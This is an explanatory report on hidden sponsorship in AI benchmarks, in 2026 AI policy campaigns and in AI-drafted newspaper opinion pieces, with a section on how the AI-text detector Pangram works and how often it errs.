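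Disclosing the sponsor has not settled how labs should report scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's Tier 4 score stayed the same, but the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within hours and stood at 83% the next day. OpenAI's page later gave 87.8% again. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Tier 4 has so few problems that each is worth about 2.4 points, so the fall to 78% amounted to four problems. That much variation could be innocent, but the lower score temporarily doubled Astra's reported lead.

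Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark avoids several of the difficulties that arose with o3. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom set AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs automatically, on a budget of $300 per problem. Nobody had the solutions in advance, so no sponsor could have received them, and every model works under the same published conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four models scored zero. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch also began auditing the quality of AI benchmarks in October.

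### The comparison with medicine

Epoch's staff and the mathematicians did the work on FrontierMath, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI wrote any part of the paper. FrontierMath is therefore a case of a hidden sponsor, without ghostwriting or guest authors. The closest medical parallel is the 1967 review of sucrose and heart disease, which had real authors and a sponsor that readers did not know about.

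The contract resembles the trial protocols that let companies review or block publications, a right the articles did not mention. But OpenAI could block disclosure only of its name and the problems. Unlike Aubrey Blumsohn, who did not have that freedom with Procter & Gamble's data, Epoch could publish any score, and in April 2025 it published one that embarrassed OpenAI.

A drug company that pays for a trial does not know in advance how the patients will fare, whereas OpenAI had most of the answers to a benchmark that its own models would be tested on. That access mattered more than the money, but the December 2024 footnote did not mention it. A rule that required only the funder's name would not have required its disclosure either. A benchmark's maker would also need to state who holds the questions and answers, and to fix the test conditions in advance, much as trial registration fixes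 the outcomes to be measured.

The lab's funding became public quickly and without a lawsuit. More than 60 mathematicians had worked on the problems, and their confidentiality agreements covered the problems but not the funding. Wyeth, by contrast, usually needed only one or two authors per article to cooperate, and they had their own reasons to keep quiet.

Epoch now names OpenAI as the funder on the benchmark's page and mentions the company's exclusive access to part of the problems. Beside Grok 4's 2% score on Tier 4, Epoch also disclosed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had paid for the test. Our World in Data repeats the OpenAI disclosure with its chart, so readers there can see who funded the benchmark without looking up the original paper.

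## Hidden sponsors of AI policy campaigns

Readers of the FrontierMath paper waited about six weeks to learn that OpenAI had supported it. During 2026, AI companies, their executives and their critics spent heavily on political persuasion, and the audience often could not tell who was paying. Journalists and activists exposed four such campaigns. The evidence ranges from a signed state filing that identifies the first campaign's sponsor to a pattern in web addresses that, for the last, points to an agency but not to its clients.

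### Child-safety groups and OpenAI's coalition

In October 2025 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on children's use of AI chatbots. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology firms had opposed it. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group that had co-sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure with similar rules, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would require companies to identify young users and protect them from emotional manipulation. Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced the agreement jointly (Common Sense Media, 2026), so anyone following the measure could know that OpenAI backed it.

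OpenAI paid for a political committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose campaign was less open than OpenAI's state filing. That filing, *Statement of Members* (2026), is a California form that Ann O'Leary of OpenAI signed under penalty of perjury. It gives the committee's full name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". It also lists Microsoft as a part-owner of the company that holds 99% of OpenAI's operating arm.

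The coalition's website and its emails to child-safety groups left OpenAI out. The San Francisco Standard revealed the connection in April, and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats the Standard's finding that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the coalition. OpenAI had reportedly pledged $10 million to promote the Act. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, gives further details from the Standard's report, though secondhand and on a software company's blog. Emails in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense" and mentioned OpenAI only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March the coalition was instead asking groups to endorse general principles on child safety, and the small-print mention of OpenAI was gone.

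Two of the 14 organisations the coalition listed at its launch resigned when they learned who was paying, and a third first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had discovered OpenAI's role earlier and refused to join. Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, quotes an organiser who called the emails "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies. The article's headline overstates OpenAI's role, because the company funded the coalition, not the groups that endorsed it.

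The filing identifies the committee's sponsor but not who decided to leave OpenAI out of the emails, and OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's questions. The Standard considered the principles vague and fairly uncontroversial, so the groups may have agreed with every one of them. But legislators would have assumed that 14 child-safety organisations had come together without a chatbot maker's help. Gloria Bachmann and Sandra Leiblum, who signed articles for Wyeth, knew that DesignWrite was preparing their texts, whereas some of the people who lent their names to this campaign did not know who wanted their support.

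Naming OpenAI did not always help the public either. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition. A viewer would have concluded that the group existed before OpenAI became involved.

OpenAI had reasons to care about the wording of any new law. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and other groups asked the company to withdraw the ballot measure, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. Gizmodo points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also heads a company that sells age verification, which the measure would have required. By then the campaign had moved from the ballot to the legislature. In August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom under its own name to support a new bill on chatbots and children.

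### Scripted videos for Build American AI

Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future, does not have to name its donors. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns a stake in OpenAI, gave a combined $50 million. Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and was spending on at least 48 congressional races.

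In spring 2026 the marketing agency SM4 offered Taylor Lorenz money to post videos for Build American AI. Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers in politics, wrote about the offer in *Wired* in May. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, reproduces long passages of her article. Agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Other creators confirmed they had received similar offers.

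The first-person sample script began "I just learned that China is trying really hard to beat the US", warned that China might get personal data "from me and my kids", and ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" The sponsor had therefore written the influencer's account of learning about the issue as well as the argument. Of the four campaigns, this one comes closest to medical ghostwriting, with the influencer as the guest author whose name the audience trusts. A physician who signed a Wyeth review could have reached its conclusion before receiving the draft, but an influencer who read this script would be making a false statement about their own experience unless they had just learned about China's efforts.

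Lorenz identified two mothers with large followings, Megan Linke and Uche Madson, who had posted videos about keeping AI development in America. Both labelled the posts as advertisements but did not name the sponsor, which belonged to a network financed by AI investors and executives. Neither woman answered Lorenz's questions. A briefing document from Build American AI described plans to move on from family and lifestyle creators to left-leaning political commentators and business figures.

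The evidence for who commissioned these videos is strong, because Lorenz received the offer directly, had the briefing document, and spoke to the agency's staff. Build American AI's open advertising is harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, one of its ads included the line "Congress must act now", but the only mention of regulation on the group's website, apart from the privacy policy, was a template letter asking legislators to remove unnecessary rules. Viewers could easily have thought the ad was calling for tighter regulation.

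The newsletter Obsolete, whose author is publishing a book of the same name, reports that Lorenz and Tyler Johnston later connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of them and shared violent images, including one of an assault rifle. If the connection is right, the industry's supporters were paying for a caricature of their opponents, and readers had no way to know that John Doomer was invented.

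### Acutus, a news site with no apparent reporters

Johnston works for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that scrutinises AI companies and publishes its investigations on the site Model Republic. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI regulation campaign group Encode, forwarded Johnston an odd request for comment. It came from "Michael Chen" of *The Wire by Acutus*, who was writing about a Tennessee AI bill and would only accept written answers. Johnston could find no reporter of that name connected with *The Wire*.

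Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that Johnston found 94 articles on Acutus, published in under four months without bylines or named editors. The site described itself as "independent reporting", and some of its articles attacked critics of the AI industry. Pangram, a detector of AI text, rated 69% of them as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human.

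The site's own code is better evidence than detectors, which make mistakes. The code that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser included its editing screens, with a button marked "Generate Story Draft" and a box of suggested questions "for the AI interviewer to ask". A public address on the site also returned each story's editing record. Half the stories went through all their corrections in 44 seconds or less. Acutus published 42 of the 94 stories even though its automated reviewer had marked them as needing revision. Johnston admits to guessing at how the parts fit together, but any reader could have opened the same pages. The code doesn't rule out that a person wrote some of the background notes or checked the quotations.

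Who paid for Acutus is less certain. Johnston found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm central to the operation of the super PAC Leading the Future, and concluded that the super PAC "appears to be funding" Acutus. The links don't prove this, because a consulting firm can run a website for any of its clients. Acutus also covered pharmacy reform, cryptocurrency, nuclear energy and franchising, which suggests the site had more than one customer.

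Leading the Future stated that it had not known of Acutus, that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. So one of its contractors used the site, but nobody has shown that the super PAC ordered the articles. The Tech Oversight Project went beyond the evidence when it announced that Leading the Future "was behind" Acutus. Wyeth, by contrast, knew what DesignWrite was doing, because its marketing staff approved the drafts. No comparable correspondence has emerged in the Acutus case.

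Acutus offered its stories free for other publishers to reprint, and a reprint would carry even less information about a story's origin. Such sites also appear outside AI politics. Tharp (2026), in *To persuade voters, campaigns and PACs make their own news brands*, found that the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and its nonprofit partner had spent more than $1.3 million in 90 days on Facebook ads from pages posing as news outlets, and that Democrats use the same method. AI lowers the cost, since a site like Acutus needs hardly any staff to produce an article nearly every day.

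### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Johnston's headline called Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", a description OpenAI rejects. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 1 June 2026) stated that the company had given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. It added that political groups should be honest about whom they represent and should not use astroturfing, which means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous public support. The statement did not mention the California coalition, although the Standard's story had appeared two months earlier.

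Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had earlier told staff in a memo that the company would not make such donations soon. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Lehane told CNN OpenAI did not give to political action committees or to nonprofits like Build American AI because it wanted to keep control of its political spending.

Critics reply in part by pointing to the people involved. *Obsolete* cites reports in *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal* that Brockman and Lehane took part in early conversations about what became Leading the Future, and that Lehane "helped set up" the group. Lehane told *Wired* he was no longer involved in its daily work. Teddy Schleifer, a *New York Times* reporter, observes that when executives donate personally, their company can disown the gift or claim credit for it as convenient.

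On 3 May Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, sent a text message to *Transformer*, a newsletter published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* quotes him as writing that four entities funded the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". As executive director, Leamer ought to know who funds it, but he may have been using the company's name loosely for Brockman. OpenAI repeated its denial when *Transformer* asked about the message.

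The public record shows that OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to the super PAC Leading the Future and that OpenAI's chief lobbyist helped start it, but no public document shows that the company itself gave money. Rozen, citing the New York Times, adds that the Brockmans backed out of a pledge to give a second $25 million. FEC filings can confirm who gave to Leading the Future, but they cannot resolve the dispute over Leamer's message because Build American AI does not have to publish its donors.

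### Tracking links from Urban Legend

On 16 November the Midas Project published Philip Dowdell's investigation of paid posts on X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identifies more than 80 influencers who probably took money to share articles on AI over more than a year. Dowdell counted each web address they promoted as a separate campaign and found at least two dozen about AI. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke", and that the Trump administration was right about China and chips, including its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips there. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

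Dowdell worked from the links. When a reader clicked on one, the browser usually went to a mycreator.studio address containing a code for the influencer and the campaign before it went to the article. Websites often track clicks, but the destination site normally does the tracking. Here an intermediary counted the clicks, as it would need to if it paid each influencer by results.

Link records tie the intermediary, mycreator.studio, to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. In 2021, mycreator.studio was already handling links from exc.to, an address that *Wired* identified in 2022 as part of the firm's campaigns. Many mycreator.studio links also lead to pages whose addresses contain "urban_legend" as the visitor's source, and none contains another source without Urban Legend. Under the firm's contract with creators, which appears in an archived copy of its software from December 2023,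 creators earn fees for "conversions", such as a click, a sign-up or a donation. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the links also shared a referral link to Urban Legend, inviting followers to become paid influencers. The firm declined to comment.

This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, and fairly good evidence that the influencers were working for pay, though an influencer whose link produced no conversions might have earned nothing. It is poor evidence of who the clients were. One post carried an advertising label and named Build American AI. Several posts promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Others served Nvidia's interests, but a post that helps a company does not prove the company paid for it, and Urban Legend's clients sometimes want opposite things.

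Some of the articles may have been paid for as well. Trending Politics filed four of its five articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising the chip sales, and the first Urban Legend link to it appeared within two and a half hours. If someone paid for both the article and its promotion, the arrangement resembles a drug company's publication plan.

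Press coverage was less cautious than Dowdell. In *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, Udinmwen (2026) treats the payments as fact and puts the influencers' reach at 14 million followers. That figure is an upper limit on the audience, since one person can follow several of them and few people see every post. In *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, Radauskas (2026) is more careful and writes that the influencers "allegedly" promoted the sales.

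A separate Midas Project investigation, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, traced thousands of posts supporting Nvidia and opposing export controls to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. The Urban Legend influencers were real people who may well have believed what they posted, but the accounts defending Huang, Nvidia's chief executive when the investigation appeared, did not belong to real people.

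### Money from people worried about AI

Supporters of AI regulation also spend money on persuasion. Anthropic has given at least $40 million to Public First Action, according to Rozen. The group opposes federal laws that would override state AI rules, while Build American AI wants one national standard to replace those rules. Anthropic announced its first $20 million publicly, so it was not a hidden sponsor, but viewers of the group's advertisements might still not know who funded them.

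The funding of journalism is a closer test of the comparison with medical ghostwriting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to cover AI for several months in established newsrooms. In *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, Tani (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that Tarbell fellows had worked at Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, The Information and the Los Angeles Times. Tarbell's funders include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has ties to Anthropic and manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

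In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofit groups that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow whose pay came partly from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC disclosed this in the article only after OpenAI complained privately. OpenAI was right to complain, because a reader could reasonably have wanted to know.

OpenAI did not dispute the reporting itself, and no one has produced evidence that Tarbell or its funders influenced it. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that the center "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company said the newsrooms' own editors supervised the fellows. Unlike Henry Miller, who received a draft from Monsanto, the fellows received none. Tani notes that some fellows' articles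 have been favourable to AI and others critical of Anthropic.

Funders can still affect coverage without writing or editing articles. Paying for reporters on one subject increases the number of stories about it and may attract applicants who already think it important. Janssen similarly gave platforms to specialists who already liked its drugs, though it chose them to sell a product, while Tarbell's newsrooms remain free to publish what they find. Tarbell's case also resembles Purdue's payments to Sally Satel's institute, although the newsrooms knew that Tarbell supported its fellows. Tani concludes that editors should think twice about such fellowships, and discloses that Semafor briefly had a Tarbell fellow.

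*Transformer* depends on the same center, which bears on its neutrality when it investigates OpenAI's political allies. But its evidence about Build American AI is a quoted message that Leamer could have disavowed, so readers do not have to assume *Transformer* is neutral to trust that evidence.

Funders also pay people who are not journalists. Another issue of the Transformer newsletter, *A secret AI framework won't work*, advertises a report on an "influencer bootcamp" meant to bring discussion of human extinction risk to TikTok. In September 2026 Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist with a large YouTube audience, said she had been offered money to make a video about AI as an existential threat. According to *Somebody Paid For That Opinion* (Avis, 2026), the organisation behind the offer had already written the sentences she was to say and chosen the sources to cite. Hossenfelder refused and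 warned that the offer would go to someone less scrupulous.

If that account is accurate, the offer was as bad as Build American AI's, and went further in one respect, because ready-made citations would have made the video look like the presenter's own research. But the evidence is much weaker. Avis does not name the organisation, and there is no published script or contract to compare with Lorenz's briefing document. Hossenfelder's account shows that at least one creator reports such an offer from the safety side, but not how common such offers are.

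Like the warfarin paper that Adriane Fugh-Berman turned down, both offers became public because the sponsor approached someone willing to disclose them. Creators who accepted such offers had no reason to talk about them.

### What US law requires

Three sets of American rules might have required these sponsors to be disclosed, but each has a large gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, requires people paid by companies to promote products on social media to disclose the payment. It makes an exception for political messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a reprinted New York Times investigation. A paid video about beating China probably falls under the exception. A post in favour of Nvidia's exports is harder to classify, since it supports a government decision that would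 directly increase one company's sales.

Federal election law requires campaigns and super PACs to report their spending, but no federal rule requires influencers to tell viewers when they are paid for political support. The FEC has received several proposals for such a rule and has never acted on them. Even the spending reports may not name the influencer, because a federal campaign can pay through a series of agencies and has to report only the first payment.

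The practice is common in both parties. A marketing agency offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, money for videos on the cost of living. It told her that disclosure "is not required" and that the videos would not mention the client, a nonprofit linked to Senate Democrats. The nonprofit told the Times that it had fully followed FEC rules, which is probably true given the Times's account of those rules. *Pay to Say* (2026), NewsGuard's report on a test before the November elections, found that 35% of the TikTok influencers NewsGuard approached would promote a candidate without disclosing the payment.

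TikTok's ban on paid political posts may encourage concealment, because a creator who admits to being paid risks losing the video. One influencer who worked for a candidate for governor of California said the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments for this reason, where it ended up in a hidden section for comments flagged as possibly offensive.

Four states require influencers to disclose paid political messages, but only in state and local races. California, one of the four, also requires state campaigns to report the payments their agencies pass on, which let The Times trace one payment from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor through three firms to the influencer Josh Greene. Legislators wrote these laws with candidates in mind, but most of the AI campaigns promoted policies.

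California requires a political committee with a sponsor to put the sponsor in its official name, so OpenAI appears in the coalition's filing, where anyone who looked up the committee could have found it. But the groups that received the coalition's emails had no particular reason to search a state database, and the emailed request did not include the committee's official name.

A federal political action committee (PAC) can choose a name that reveals almost nothing. The Conversation's *Don't Trust The Name On The PAC* (2026) argues that PACs, which have raised about $6.3 billion since January 2025, owe part of their influence to their names. Bellingcat, an investigative group, examined more than 300 online video campaigns for and against congressional candidates. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one ad praising a Utah Democrat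 for having "fought back against MAGA" and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Google's public archive lists the Utah ad's advertiser as "Think Big". A voter who checked the archive would have had to search further to learn that Think Big had any connection to AI.

In June Mark Takano, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill to require anyone paid by a candidate or political committee to disclose the payment clearly in their posts. Takano concedes that campaigns could still hide payments behind layers of contractors. Build American AI, a nonprofit, could also argue that the bill does not cover its videos about China because they were not the work of a political committee.

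## Opinion articles drafted by AI under a person's name

In August 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* published a column by a billionaire investor, who then said AI had helped write it. The newspaper's opinion editor defended the practice. The column is an example of AI-drafted commentary, which is opinion or analysis published under a person's name but worded largely by a language model. It differs from the scripts Build American AI offered to influencers because no reporter has found a sponsor behind it.

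### Stanley Druckenmiller's column

Stanley Druckenmiller founded the hedge fund firm Duquesne Capital and once mentored Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In a column on Monday 24 August, he criticised Bessent for having the government buy back long-term bonds to hold interest rates down. The column was not about AI. Readers soon noticed phrases they associated with chatbots, such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management", and ran the text through the AI detector Pangram, which scored it as 100% AI.

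Druckenmiller confirmed the next day that he had used AI. NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* quotes him saying that he wrote everything with it "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems". He denied that AI had produced "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. Nobody else has seen the drafts, so readers cannot tell which sentences were his.

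Paul Gigot, who runs the Wall Street Journal's editorial page, said that what mattered was whether a contributor's article made the author's own original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. He added that nobody could doubt Druckenmiller's column was his "genuine opinion". *Much ado about artificial intelligence* (Roush, 2026) reproduces much of the column Gigot then wrote. Gigot forbids his own staff to let AI draft anything, because readers need to know that they are not "subcontracting our ideas or prose to the amalgamation of a machine". He holds outside contributors to a looser rule because, he argues, they are not professional writers, and many politicians and chief executives already rely on speechwriters or hire a Washington writing firm. He suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with his earlier columns. *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's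 use of AI to write op-ed* (Nover, 2026) reports that the Journal did not tell readers about the AI, even after Druckenmiller had confirmed its use.

Gigot's defence contains two tests, one of sincerity and one of originality. Henry Miller's Forbes column on glyphosate would have passed the first and failed the second, because the opinion was almost certainly his own but Monsanto had supplied the argument. Originality is the better test, and it is stricter than the standard Wyeth's defenders proposed, which required only an author's final approval. But an editor cannot easily apply it to a finished text. Gigot relied on having known Druckenmiller for years, which helps an editor judge what an author believes but is little help in judging where a particular draft came from.

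### The critics

Several critics objected mainly to the lack of disclosure. The technology investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" to publish an AI-generated piece without saying so in the first sentence. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy project at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Nover that the Journal should at least have disclosed the use of AI. LoGiurato (2026) reported in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some Journal reporters and the newsroom's union were worried about the precedent. Gigot dismissed his critics as "media hall monitors".

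Others rejected the comparison with a calculator. Susie Banikarim points out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop* that a calculator performs one defined task and cannot decide what assumptions a financial model should make. A language model asked to turn an opinion into 800 words selects the examples, order and emphasis, which make up much of what a column adds to an opinion.

Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host, thought the fuss was misplaced because underlings had always written columns for prominent people, and the only lasting question was whether the writing was good. That standard works for readers who can judge the argument themselves. Most people cannot say whether the Treasury should buy back its bonds, so they rely on Druckenmiller's decades of experience, which is also why Gigot published him. It therefore matters to them how much of that experience went into the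 text.

The journalism scholar Dan Kennedy accepts the comparison with human ghostwriters but concludes that newspapers should disclose when either a ghostwriter or an AI has written a chief executive's column (*AI commentaries are an abomination*, Kennedy 2026). He thinks readers would be right to find the argument weaker. He was answering Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter on journalism and considers disclosure less pressing because readers roughly understand how such columns are written. Tofel wants editors to find out who or what did the writing and make sure that the named author stands behind every word. His rule would inform only editors, while Kennedy's would also inform the public, who may assume that a chief executive had help but have no reason to assume it of a professor.

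Readers also treat authors unequally. Earlier in August, the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to condense his draft of a *Financial Times* column on tariffs. The newspaper, whose code forbids AI in the writing process, attached a note to the column. Shortening one's own draft seems a smaller matter than what Druckenmiller described, yet Hausmann drew the harsher response. According to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex*, many finance readers were happy to overlook Druckenmiller's method or even praise it. Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, reports that two novelists lost lucrative book deals after accusations of AI use.

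### Whether the ideas were the author's

Both Druckenmiller and Gigot said that the ideas in the column were Druckenmiller's, which is easy to believe because he had long held strong views on bonds. Authors in general may find it harder to be sure. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, argues that writers who use AI will insist that their ideas are their own when they may be unable to tell.

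*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, gives the worry some experimental support. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. People with a slanted assistant tended to favour the same side, both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Few of them had Druckenmiller's kind of expertise, and a person with firm opinions would probably move less. But by the time they finished writing, the opinion was sincerely theirs, so Gigot's sincerity test could not have detected the assistant's influence.

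### What other newspapers allow

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would follow the Journal. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, reports that none of those who replied would. The *Los Angeles Times* lets outside writers use AI for research but not for text. *USA Today* allows AI only for basic spelling and grammar checks. Chris Jones of the *Chicago Tribune* wants opinions "crafted and honed by humans". AI drafted Abu-Fadel's article, which has a label at the end disclosing this.

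Editors who had already refused AI text in public were the most likely to answer Benton, so the replies may overstate how united newspapers are. Several editors admitted that they could not enforce their rules. Megan Schrader of *The Denver Post*, which screens submissions with a detector, was certain that the paper had unknowingly printed AI-written material. Helen Jung of *The Oregonian* had tried detectors and did not find them especially reliable. Like Gigot, she saw that it would be hard to forbid ordinary contributors to polish a text with AI when newspapers print columns that communications staff write for executives and officials. She still refused to let AI generate the argument or the draft.

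*The New York Times* has the most detailed ban. Its May 2026 guidance forbids contributors to use generative AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their work, according to *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Times tightened its rules after a freelancer's AI tool put passages from a *Guardian* review into a book review. Human ghostwriters may also copy other people's work, but a freelancer who asks a model for a draft may not know whose sentences are in it.

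### From bonds to AI policy

Gigot's rule also applies to non-financial subjects. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) reports that the outlet's media editor called the defence a "precedent-setting moment". The companies whose models people use for drafting have little at stake in the Treasury's purchases of its own bonds but a great deal in laws on AI safety, copyright and chip exports.

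Suppose an economist with no ties to any lab uses a chatbot to draft a column against licensing AI models. The economist holds the view sincerely and has the standing to express it, so the column passes both of Gigot's tests. Readers would not learn that a product of one of the companies facing the licence had helped to phrase the argument, and the same would be true of a column in favour of licensing. The newspaper may also have an interest, since the Journal's parent company, News Corp, has a content partnership with OpenAI. Nover, who wrote for *The Washington Post*, disclosed that the Post has one as well. Neither partnership is evidence that anyone has influenced an opinion page.

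### How Pangram classifies text

Most of what researchers know about AI in newspapers comes from Pangram, a neural network that detects AI-written text. Its developers, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, described how they trained it in a 2024 technical report. They took documents written by people and had language models write a counterpart to each on the same topic and at a similar length, so that the network had to learn differences in style rather than subject. They then ran the network on a large stock of human writing, collected the documents it wrongly classified as AI, generated counterparts to those, and trained it again on the enlarged set. Pangram classifies a full article in segments and labels it mixed if it finds both human and AI text.

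Estimates of Pangram's false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it labels as AI, vary a hundredfold. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, cite the company's own figure of about 0.001% for news and an independent estimate of 0.08%. They also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles that newspapers had published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot, and it flagged five, or 0.10%.

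Even the highest of these false-positive rates is low enough to estimate how common AI use is in a large set of articles. Russell and colleagues checked 3,420 opinion articles from the summer of 2025. At a false-positive rate of 0.10%, Pangram would have flagged three or four of them by mistake, and it flagged about 156. The same figures imply that roughly one flag in 45 was wrong, which is a serious error rate for an accusation against a named person.

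The true rate of false positives could be higher now, because writers have read a great deal of chatbot prose since 2022 and may have picked up its habits. Research at Stanford found that some earlier detectors often flagged essays by people writing in a second language. Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, who is from Venezuela, raised this objection when Pangram rated one of his columns in *The Washington Post* as 100% AI. He said the thinking was his and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. The score and his account may both be right, because a model asked to refine a paragraph often rewrites it.

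In another case the author denies using AI at all. On 25 November *The New York Times* published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert on families who fall out over politics. Pangram attributed over 70% of the essay to AI, and over 90% of several other articles he had published in 2026, but rated his articles from the 2010s as entirely human. Alpert told Harrison Dupré that he had written the essay himself, that it had been shaped by several rounds of editing, and that his style had changed over the years. He also asked whether writers must now document their drafting to defend themselves. The change between his older and newer articles is stronger evidence than any one score, but it does not prove he is wrong.

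Detectors also miss AI text. Russell and colleagues found that a second detector, GPTZero, gave the same label as Pangram to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78.4% of those it labeled AI. They think the lower agreement on AI articles is mostly because the two detectors treat mixed articles differently. Neither detector should catch a person who takes an argument from a chatbot and puts it in their own words.

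No AI detector can show whose ideas an article contains or who paid for it. Pangram would presumably have classified Monsanto's draft for Miller as human-written, since company staff wrote it in 2015. An article can also get a high score even if its author spent a week on the argument and dictated every point to the model.

### AI text in news and opinion pages

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and 44,803 opinion articles published in the Times, the Post and the Journal since August 2022. For *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026), Reed Albergotti of Semafor later ran a month of guest columns from the same three papers through the AI detector.

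| Articles | Period | Number | Flagged as wholly or partly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 1,528 newspapers | June to September 2025 | 186,507 | 9.1% |
| News, the three national papers | June to September 2025 | about 10,000 | 0.7% |
| All opinion, the three national papers | June to September 2025 | 3,420 | 4.6% |
| Guest columns only, the three national papers | July to August 2026 | 310 | 16.1% |

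Albergotti counted only guest columns, while the 2025 figure includes the papers' own columnists, who almost never use AI. The last two rows therefore do not show that AI use more than tripled in a year. The trend within the first study is more reliable. In that study, Pangram flagged 0.1% of the opinion articles from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025.

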